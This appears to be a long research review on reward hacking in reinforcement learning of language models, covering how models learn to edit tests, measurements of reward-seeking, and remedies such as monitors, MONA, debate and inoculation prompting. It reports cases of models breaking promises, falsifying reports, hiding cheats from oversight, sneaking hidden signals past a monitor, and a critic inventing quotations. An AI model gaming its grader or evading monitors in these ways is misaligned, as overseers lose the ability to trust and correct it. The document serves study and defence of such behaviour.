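An agent that has repeatedly earned full marks by editing tests could have learned the narrow trick of changing the expected answer when a test fails and it can edit the file. It could have learned a disposition to cheat, and so look for any way around a task it finds hard. Or it could have learned reward-seeking, which means paying attention to whatever the grader rewards and supplying it.

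On the calendar program, all three lead to the same edit and the same score, so the training software makes the same update. They lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

| Situation | Narrow trick | Disposition to cheat | Attention to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test file is locked, but a solution is online | Works honestly | Copies the solution | Copies it if the grader seems unlikely to object |
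| The agent believes that its grader rewards honesty | Still edits any open test | Cheats if it can | Behaves honestly |
| The task has no tests and no grader | Works honestly | Cheats if that is easier | Hard to predict |

The least worrying thing a model can learn from being rewarded for bad actions is a narrow trick, and models do learn such tricks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models using RL with a flawed coding grader. Most came to rely on one dominant trick, which then spread to other agents that worked with them. EleutherAI suspects from its own experiments that model families also differ in how readily they go from one exploit to looking for others.

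More general lessons can earn more reward, however. Suppose 2% of training tasks have a test the model can edit and 10% have some flaw. Learning to edit tests helps on the 2%. A general disposition to cheat helps on the 10%, but loses reward wherever the grader catches it. An agent that works out what each grader rewards can exploit the flawed tasks and do honest work on the others, where knowing what the grader checks is also useful. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore expect more reward-seeking as developers do more RL. They also point out that reward-seeking is hard to train away, because a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly gets the same score as a model that does what its developers intend.

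### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To detect reward-seeking, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. They could describe such a conflict in the prompt, but capable models tend to suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried this with GPT-5.5. The model treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. It might have cared about the user, or it might have guessed that the real grader would reward siding with the user.

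The researchers therefore changed what models believed by training them on fictional documents. For each belief, an AI model wrote about 4,600 memos, news articles, academic papers and other texts, roughly 10 million tokens in all. The model being studied then learned to predict this text, much as it had in pretraining. The documents described what each party prefers but never how an AI model behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

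A model's response to a belief about its grader alone turned out to be ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts writing them, the reason may be that it concluded users want them too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that EU law favored list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing them.

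The final method gives two parties opposite preferences and trains two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions, and another party $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. The second copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each one uses $f$:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

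If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model favours the other party. A general tendency to use list comprehensions raises the rate in both copies, so it cancels out.

A difference in percentages can understate the effect when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore use log-odds:

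$$\Delta_f=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates in the first formula. A rise from 98% to 99% adds one percentage point to the plain gap, but it roughly doubles the odds, so it adds about 0.7 to the log-odds gap.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an RL run that OpenAI used to make its o3 model more capable. None had received safety training. The features were three coding style choices: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. With three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies.

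During RL, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties tended to grow, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The researchers put the probability that each gap rose between the first and last checkpoints at almost 100%. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader stayed flat or changed less. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but weaker and less consistent on longer programming exercises.

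Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, an agent needed a particular editing tool to finish its work, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

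| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators.

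The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that finishing the task was what counted. The documents may also have encouraged honesty in general by mentioning it so often, since the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before whichever belief it learned.

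The 9% came from a copy that believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done by any means. It was honest even though it thought its developers wanted otherwise. A large grader gap therefore means that a model's honesty depends on what it thinks its grader rewards, not that the model is dishonest.

### A model that had learned to edit tests

The o3 checkpoints show that reward-seeking grew during RL, but not that rewarded cheating caused it. Højmark and colleagues looked for evidence of the effect of cheating in two models that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR on coding tasks. Like the agent in the calendar example, both had learned to pass by changing the test files. The researchers gave these models and the unmodified originals the same documents about coding style.

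For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. These results matched Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more than Kimi K2.5 had.

These numbers help to separate the three lessons, because only attention to the grader predicts that a model will change how it builds lists. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the change, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. A general disposition to cheat would not explain it either, because a list comprehension is no more of a cheat than a loop.

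A follow-up test also suggests that the model learned more than a narrow trick. After training on the documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited test files in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original. But 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original, it passed a test that can only be passed by cheating. It mostly did this by writing a special case into its solution, which was not the kind of cheating its training had focused on.

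The comparison lacks an important control. The cheating models had extra RL that the originals did not, and the o3 run suggests that RL can increase reward-seeking even without cheating. A third version, trained for as long on tests it could not edit, would show how much of the rise from 33 to 86 was due to cheating. The 2025 post on deliberate reward hacking lists as an open question whether RL teaches models to cheat even when every reward is correct, or whether some cheating must first succeed in training. If RL alone is enough, accurate reinforcement would not prevent the problem, and the first premise would be unnecessary.

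### How far to trust the measurement

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version favoured. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training shifted its preference towards users on every set. This is plausible, but it means the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for identifying whom a single model favours.

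One party's documents may also be more believable or appealing than the other's, which could bias a single measurement. Such differences cannot easily explain a gap that grows between checkpoints, since every checkpoint learned from the same documents. Training on millions of tokens of fiction may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. Most results come from one trained copy per setting. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by no more than 4 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

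The main limitation is scope, because the upward trend comes from a single RL run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. A model that attends to its grader when writing code may not do so in conversation. The checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that the public used. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to recall the documents while working.

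A simpler measure shows no such growth. On prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of attempts and acted to please a grader in 39% to 42%. The researchers distrust such measures because models can recognise the prompts as tests and may act on a belief without writing it down. But their preferred method, which uses fake documents, may also become unreliable. In a forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of its authors expected more capable models to recognise that such documents are fake.

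### From mild cheating to serious harm

In other experiments, researchers take a model that has learned to cheat in small ways and test whether it will cheat when the consequences are worse. One group generated nearly 9,000 written scenarios and, in each, told the model how its reward would be calculated and made clear that the possible cheat was forbidden. In one scenario, a drone earns a point for every hot spot it finds in a burnt warehouse. It can earn more points by starting fires with its welding torch and then deleting the torch from its log.

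The researchers used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on about 750 scenarios in which cheating did only minor harm, such as sending an unauthorised notification to a few phones. They then tested it on scenarios in which cheating did serious harm and succeeded only if the model also evaded some form of oversight:

| Training scenarios | Cheated successfully before | Cheated successfully after |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, half with oversight | 28% | 78% |
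| Minor harm, none with oversight | 23% | 50% |

The second row is more striking because the training examples contained no oversight to evade, so the model had to work out for itself that it needed to hide what it had done. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed in that test, which is weak evidence that more capable models generalize more broadly from their training.

It is less clear which lesson GPT-4.1 learned. Its training examples maximised the stated reward by any means, including honest work where cheating would not increase the reward. The model may have learned to read the scoring rule and do whatever it rewards, which would explain why it also took steps to avoid penalties. The scenarios made this easy because they included the rule and a statement that the model was in training. They were also artificial and similar in structure. People checked 25 of the scenarios meant to allow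 cheating and found that 22 worked as intended. The increases are too large for faulty scenarios to explain, but the researchers supplied the cheating as example answers, so the experiment doesn't show that RL would have led the model to cheat.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which models that had learned easily discovered cheats went on to more severe ones, such as tampering with their own reward, without being trained to do so. Rogero reports Anthropic's finding that models that learned to cheat in RL went on to misbehave more broadly.

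### When earlier training protects a model

A model that starts RL with good habits might never try the harmful action, and training can't reward an action the model never tries. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this with 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They adapted simulated users from Williams and Carroll's study of manipulation so that half would reward harmful or biased answers and half would not. Even with the users who rewarded such answers, a model could earn a high reward safely, for example by asking thoughtful questions.

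The researchers trained each model with GRPO in three settings and scored how harmful its answers were to each half. They then ranked the models by the largest difference between the two scores, and compared this with their ranking by size. A correlation of 1 means that the largest models targeted susceptible users most, and −1 means that they did so least:

| Setting | What the harmful answer does | Correlation with model size |
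|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encourages a harmful habit | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encourages a harmful first step, such as taking up smoking | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agrees with the user's ideology | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more harmful as general advisers, even though the two jobs are similar. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlation came close to the negative one found in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing when a user wants approval and exploiting it.

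Larger size alone did not keep models from becoming harmful in the therapy setting. Two models with 7 billion weights that had only been pretrained became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models with 7 billion weights showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues credit safety training for this protection, which they demonstrate for the therapy setting, but chat models have also learned to follow instructions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The effect of model size changed direction from one setting to another.

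The protection was also hard to predict. Three models from one family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, showed no sign of targeting susceptible users at the start of training in the therapy setting. The smallest stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended up worse than models a fraction of its size. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would go wrong. A sycophancy test did, but only in the advice setting.

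These were small models, and other AI models simulated the users and were the main judges of harm. The result still qualifies the second premise, because some models learned to exploit people while others, trained with the same kind of reward, learned to be pleasant without doing harm. It is also relevant to the GPT-4.1 experiment, because a model's own good habits protect it in RL, and supervised training on other people's examples bypasses that protection.

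### Does a model want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a model but does not thereby become the model's goal, though many versions of the risk argument assume it does. The reward is only a multiplier in the update formula, and the model never receives it as something to observe or pursue. A model can therefore earn high rewards throughout its existence without having any concept of reward.

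Simple systems support this. OpenAI trained an RL agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking, since nothing suggests that the agent had any concept of a grader. They accept Turner's point and build it into their definition of reward-seeking.

The objection doesn't affect the first premise, because a grader can reward an edited test regardless of the model's goals. It applies to only one version of the second premise, that the model learns to seek reward, because being rewarded in training doesn't show that a model has reward as its goal. The same rewards could still produce a narrow trick or a disposition to cheat, neither of which requires that goal.

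The objection matters less to the third premise than it seems to. A model that cared only about reward would have no obvious motive to cheat where nobody could reward it, but a model with a habit of cheating could do so even without a grader. Cotra argues that a model with quite different goals would also have reason to score well while people controlled its training. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish such a model from one that values reward for its own sake, because both do what they believe the grader rewards.

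The o3 results show that attention to the grader developed in one case. This is compatible with Turner's claim, which is about what follows automatically from training. A reader in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that pretraining gives a model concepts such as tests, examiners and success criteria, and that RL strengthens them whenever they help produce a high-scoring answer. The model would then think about graders because doing so had been useful, without necessarily wanting anything from them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

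To discuss such models without settling what they want, Redwood Research defines a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern in a model's behaviour that favours actions the model believes will lead to reward. This definition describes which inputs lead to which outputs, and doesn't imply that the model has a long-term goal or that any part of the network resembles a desire. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could equally favour similar motivations, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. A test that checks only whether a model pays attention to the grader could miss these.

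Anthropic has some evidence on how much harm a model's attention to the grader does. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signs of awareness of a grader. The model's reward fell, so this awareness had been affecting its behaviour. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage, and the researchers saw no marked increase in serious misbehaviour.

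## Ways to reward fewer bad actions, and what each costs

No tested remedy works for every kind of rewarded bad action, partly because each acts at a single point in training. Developers can remove faulty tasks beforehand, correct the reward after an attempt, reward steps instead of results, give the judge more help, or change what the model learns from a reward that is still wrong.

### Repairing tasks before training

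A task whose tests don't match its instruction rewards the wrong thing for as long as it stays in the training set. The Qwen Team uses the AI reviewer described earlier to filter out such tasks. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the reviewer works much like a coding agent, opening the task's software environment, reading files and running commands before it reaches a verdict.

The team ran RL on an internal model with and without the filter. With the filter, the model solved more problems on two software repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about as many on a third, SWE-bench Verified. Broken tasks favour cheating, so the filter probably reduces it too, but these comparisons didn't measure how often the model cheated.

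The main drawback is the computing required. The reviewer took between 24 and 37 steps per task on average, depending on the set-up, and the team combined three or five verdicts on each task. Developers do this once per task rather than for every attempt. The reviewer also makes mistakes, even when given worked examples and the original fix, so the filter will discard some sound tasks and keep some faulty ones.

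A sound task can also reward a bad action, because an agent can pass it by downloading the published fix. Changing the order of the tasks, as Deng and colleagues did with SimHack, delays cheating but doesn't remove the loophole.

### Penalising suspicious attempts

The Qwen Team's monitor runs during RL, after the tests have run and before the model learns from the result. It checks the actions in each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the project's original fix or opening a web page that shows it. If an attempt matches a pattern, the training software subtracts a penalty from its reward.

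The team updates the list during training, because a fixed list would miss shortcuts that the model discovers only after it has become more capable. An AI reviewer periodically reads a sample of recent attempts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it keeps finding the same new trick, the team adds that trick to the list.

The team compared versions of a model trained with and without the monitor. The figures are percentages of all attempts:

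| Benchmark | Passed, flagged as cheating: without → with monitor | Passed, not flagged: without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35 → 0.70 | 36.49 → 64.98 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76 → 0.84 | 50.73 → 66.33 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61 → 0.13 | 33.43 → 50.27 |
| Average | 28.57 → 0.56 | 40.22 → 60.53 |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both kinds of pass, fell from 68.8% to 61.1% on average. A developer who looked only at that number would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

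Both measures in the table also depend on the monitor. Cheating that it misses counts as a clean success, so the clean rate would rise if the model merely switched to tricks not on the monitor's list. Assuming every unflagged pass from the model trained without the monitor was honest, the whole gain would disappear if about a third of the unflagged passes from the model trained with it (20.3 of 60.5 points) were undetected cheats. That seems unlikely, but a smaller share is quite possible, and only a separate check not used in training could measure it. The monitor may also flag honest work, since programmers often read a project's history for good reasons. In that case, the model trained without the monitor passed honestly more often than its 40.22% clean rate indicates.

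Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop. Rogero notes this problem with monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

### Rewarding sound steps

The monitor checks an attempt's steps only to decide whether to deduct reward. *Process supervision* goes further and bases the reward on the quality of each step. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer by luck. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains how process supervision differs from outcome supervision, which judges only the final answer, in training a verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution is correct. Outcome supervision trains the verifier to rate a solution as good even when faulty reasoning reached the right answer by luck. In process supervision, a person marks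 every step as right or wrong, and the verifier learns to predict those marks.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two methods in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human labels for every step were too expensive for a large comparison, so the researchers had a big verifier stand in for people. They trained smaller verifiers on the same solutions, up to 200 for each problem, and varied only the kind of label:

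- a verdict from the big verifier on each step;
- a verdict from the big verifier on the whole solution;
- a check of the final answer against the known one.

Labeling each step gave the best results at every amount of data. Judging the whole solution worked noticeably better than checking only the final answer, which accepts lucky guesses. Lightman and colleagues treat whole-solution judgments as the fairer comparison with step labels, because they think lucky guesses are more common on their problems than in general.

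*FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that a system that used step labels from people solved 78% of questions from a set of competition problems. The 2023 review of cheap improvements reports a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision, with a significant labour cost. These experiments show that step labels produce a better judge of mathematical solutions, but not how reliable that judge would remain if a policy trained against it for a long time.

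Results from mathematics may also understate the value of judging steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, points out that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers already encourages correct reasoning. They expect this link to be weaker elsewhere. In the calendar program, for example, the bad step makes the test pass. But steps outside mathematics can also be harder to judge. There may be no clear answer to whether an agent should have opened a certain file, as there is to whether a line of algebra is valid. *FindTheFlaws* lists as an open question whether verifiers trained on mathematical steps can find errors in medicine, law or biology.

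Judging coding agents' unfinished work can at least save money. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped each training attempt after a fixed number of turns and had an AI judge score it against a checklist for that task. Their model solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on complete attempts, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The method is meant to reduce cost, not cheating, and may preserve some cheats. A stronger model wrote the checklists by comparing past attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed, so if a past attempt had passed by cheating, the checklist could reward the early signs of that cheat. The checklist and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60–65% of the time.

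### MONA

Judging steps one by one doesn't prevent a model from learning a plan in which an innocent-looking early step makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary RL encourages such plans, because it gives each step credit for everything that follows. When the model is in situation $s_i$, ordinary RL trains it to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

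The first term is the reward for this step. The sum adds the rewards for all later steps up to the last one, $T$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of distant rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, replace the sum with an overseer's opinion:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The training optimizes only one step ahead, and any longer foresight comes from the overseer.

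In one experiment, the model had to write its own tests. Given a programming problem in plain English, it first wrote ten tests, which an AI rater scored between 0 and 1 for being valid and correct. Then the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. Small penalties discouraged missing tests and long programs. Nobody told the rater to check whether the tests covered the whole problem.

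Suppose the problem is to calculate how many days a month has. The model could write ten varied tests, or it could write ten that all ask about April and then submit a program that always returns 30. With invented scores:

| Tests the model writes | Rater's score for the tests | Share of tests its program passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different months | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| April ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

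Ordinary RL trains the first step on the total score, which reinforces the April tests. MONA trains that step only on the rater's score, which reinforces the varied tests instead, so the model can then raise its second score only by writing a better program.

The real results followed this pattern. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers repeated each training run with ten random seeds. Models trained with ordinary RL earned more reward, but they learned to write tests that nearly any program could pass, and their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they say this may have affected what it tried.

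In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the model did not write April tests anyway. If the rater cared only about correctness, ten copies of one correct test would score as well as ten varied tests, and MONA would not discourage the copies. Lindner replied that the rater probably gave varied tests slightly higher scores without being told to, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The team had not run the experiment with a rater that judged only correctness. So MONA seems to need either an overseer who scores the first step of an honest plan slightly higher than the first step of a dishonest one, or a model that rarely tries the dishonest plan. The overseer doesn't need to be able to detect the dishonest plan.

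The approval must also come before anyone sees the result. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. MONA prevented it, but the hidden signals came back when the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task.

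MONA doesn't address cheats that take a single step, such as flattery. In the test-writing experiment, a model could still write a program that stores the answer to each test, which is what the penalty on long programs was meant to discourage. For the calendar program with a fixed test, MONA would stop the edit from earning credit when the test later passes, but the overseer would still have to judge the edit itself correctly.

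The drawback is that the model cannot learn good strategies that its overseer does not appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They developed MONA for later systems whose plans people may not be able to follow. For current systems, they do not recommend it and suggest trying better monitoring first.

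### Giving the judge a critic

Every method that relies on a judge's opinion works better with a better judge. One way to improve judgement is to have an AI model point out problems in an answer before the judge decides. In a *debate*, a second model argues back, and the judge sees both sides. For example, a judge may not notice anything wrong with the repair that treats every fourth year as a leap year, but a critic that mentions the year 2100 gives the judge something to check.

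*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. The paper compared a judge that saw only the proposer's defence with one that also saw the response of a critic that could agree or disagree.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. An improvement of this size could matter a lot in training. If 20% of attempts are good and the judge accepts all of them, accepting 10% of bad attempts instead of 20% would reduce the share of rewards going to bad attempts from 44% to 29%.

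In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also did less of its own checking after reading a critique, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it has information the judge lacks and the judge verifies the criticism, though they caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less work. Their experiment labelled answers but did not train a model on the labels.

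Training puts much more pressure on the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) therefore tested a critic during RL. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model was trained to solve difficult mathematics problems, and a smaller, fixed model judged the solutions without knowing the correct answers. In the debate version, the model being trained also played the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic each earned their share of the votes, so six votes for the solver earned it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

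Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse:

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
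|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward from the known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the known answers. The results after the peak matter more than the two-point gain at the peak, because developers who didn't know the right answers could have stopped training late without losing much.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, but such a limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable. The researchers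 also told some critics to be fair and confirm correct solutions, but training still rewarded these critics for winning, and they became as combative as the rest. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

Training with a critic took more steps to reach its peak, and half of each batch went to the critic. Other ways of helping the judge did worse than no help. Showing it two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver number its steps lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues note that their results cover only mathematics, where false claims are easier to expose than in matters of taste or values.

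The newest evidence on human judges is moderately encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked each to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific topic. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Questioning a single model that argued for one side did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

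Debate had mixed results for AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Some weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These results come from one pair of models, so it is still unclear which format is better.

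### Permitting the cheat during training

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the faulty reward but aims to change what the model learns from it. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or even requests the cheat, and they remove it afterward. A model that edits the test under this instruction is following instructions, so the reward for the edit shouldn't teach it to disobey. One version in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model that the run is meant to find weaknesses in the training tasks, and adds: "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

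*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as moving the triggers for bad behaviour out of the prompts that a model normally sees. Ideally, the model learns to cheat only when told that cheating is fine, rather than to cheat in general.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, tested it by using SFT to train a model with 7 billion weights on programming examples that all contained cheats. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, presumably because it learned the form of a good answer from the examples without learning to cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

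In *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated in nearly 100% of attempts while a line in the prompt hinted at the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that line. Rogero reports that Anthropic found that inoculation worked better than its other attempts to keep learned cheating from spreading to deception and sabotage. Further training with human feedback removed such behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic has since used inoculation for some of its main models, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

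That paper's review of earlier work also lists several gaps. Inoculation gives only partial protection when the cheating comes from RL. A sentence that resembles the inoculation prompt can trigger the bad behaviour later, even if it means the opposite, so a user who writes "cheating is not acceptable here" might cause the model to cheat. Part of inoculation's effect may come from using any fixed prompt in training, although the poor results with unrelated instructions suggest this is not the whole explanation. One proposed fix puts a password in the training instruction so that developers can block that password after release.

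Inoculation takes almost no work to add, but the model still practises the cheat during training. If editing the test earns full reward and the prompt allows it, training gives the model no incentive to learn to fix the code. Inoculation therefore does more to limit the spread of bad behaviour than to teach the skill the developers wanted.

### Protecting the model's default behaviour

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a penalty meant to keep both the skill and the good behaviour. The paper first considers why some habits stay in the context where a model learned them and others spread, as the goblins did. It suggests that a model has a default persona, which is how it behaves without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour in every other role. Training that changes the default persona would then affect its behaviour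 in all of them.

To test this, they used SFT to produce 120 models under different *system prompts*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The greater the distance, the more the new habit stayed limited to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another. If the researchers first taught a model to cheat without a system prompt, cheating it later learned under a special prompt spread almost everywhere. Inoculation might fail for the same reason in a model that has already learned to cheat by default.

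Their remedy, *persona-preserving regularisation*, trains the model under one system prompt and penalises it for changing under the default one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta;\,s_{\text{tr}})+w\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\varnothing,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_\varnothing,x)\big)$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual RL objective written as a loss, $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the system prompt used in training, and $s_\varnothing$ is the default with no added system prompt. The weight $w$ was 0.05. The new penalty lets the model change under the training prompt as long as its default behaviour stays the same, whereas the ordinary KL penalty also holds back useful learning.

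The researchers tried it on programming problems with a loophole familiar from the SimHack runs, in which the model can define its own `run_tests()` function and get full marks. They trained a model with 4 billion weights under a prompt about being a programmer, then tested it under that prompt and three others:

| Training | Correct solutions, training prompt | Correct solutions, default prompt | Cheating rate, range over four prompts |
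|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.4% | 43.3% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO with the KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% |
| GRPO with an inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 40.0% | 23.3–45.1% |
| GRPO with the persona penalty | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0–0.2% |

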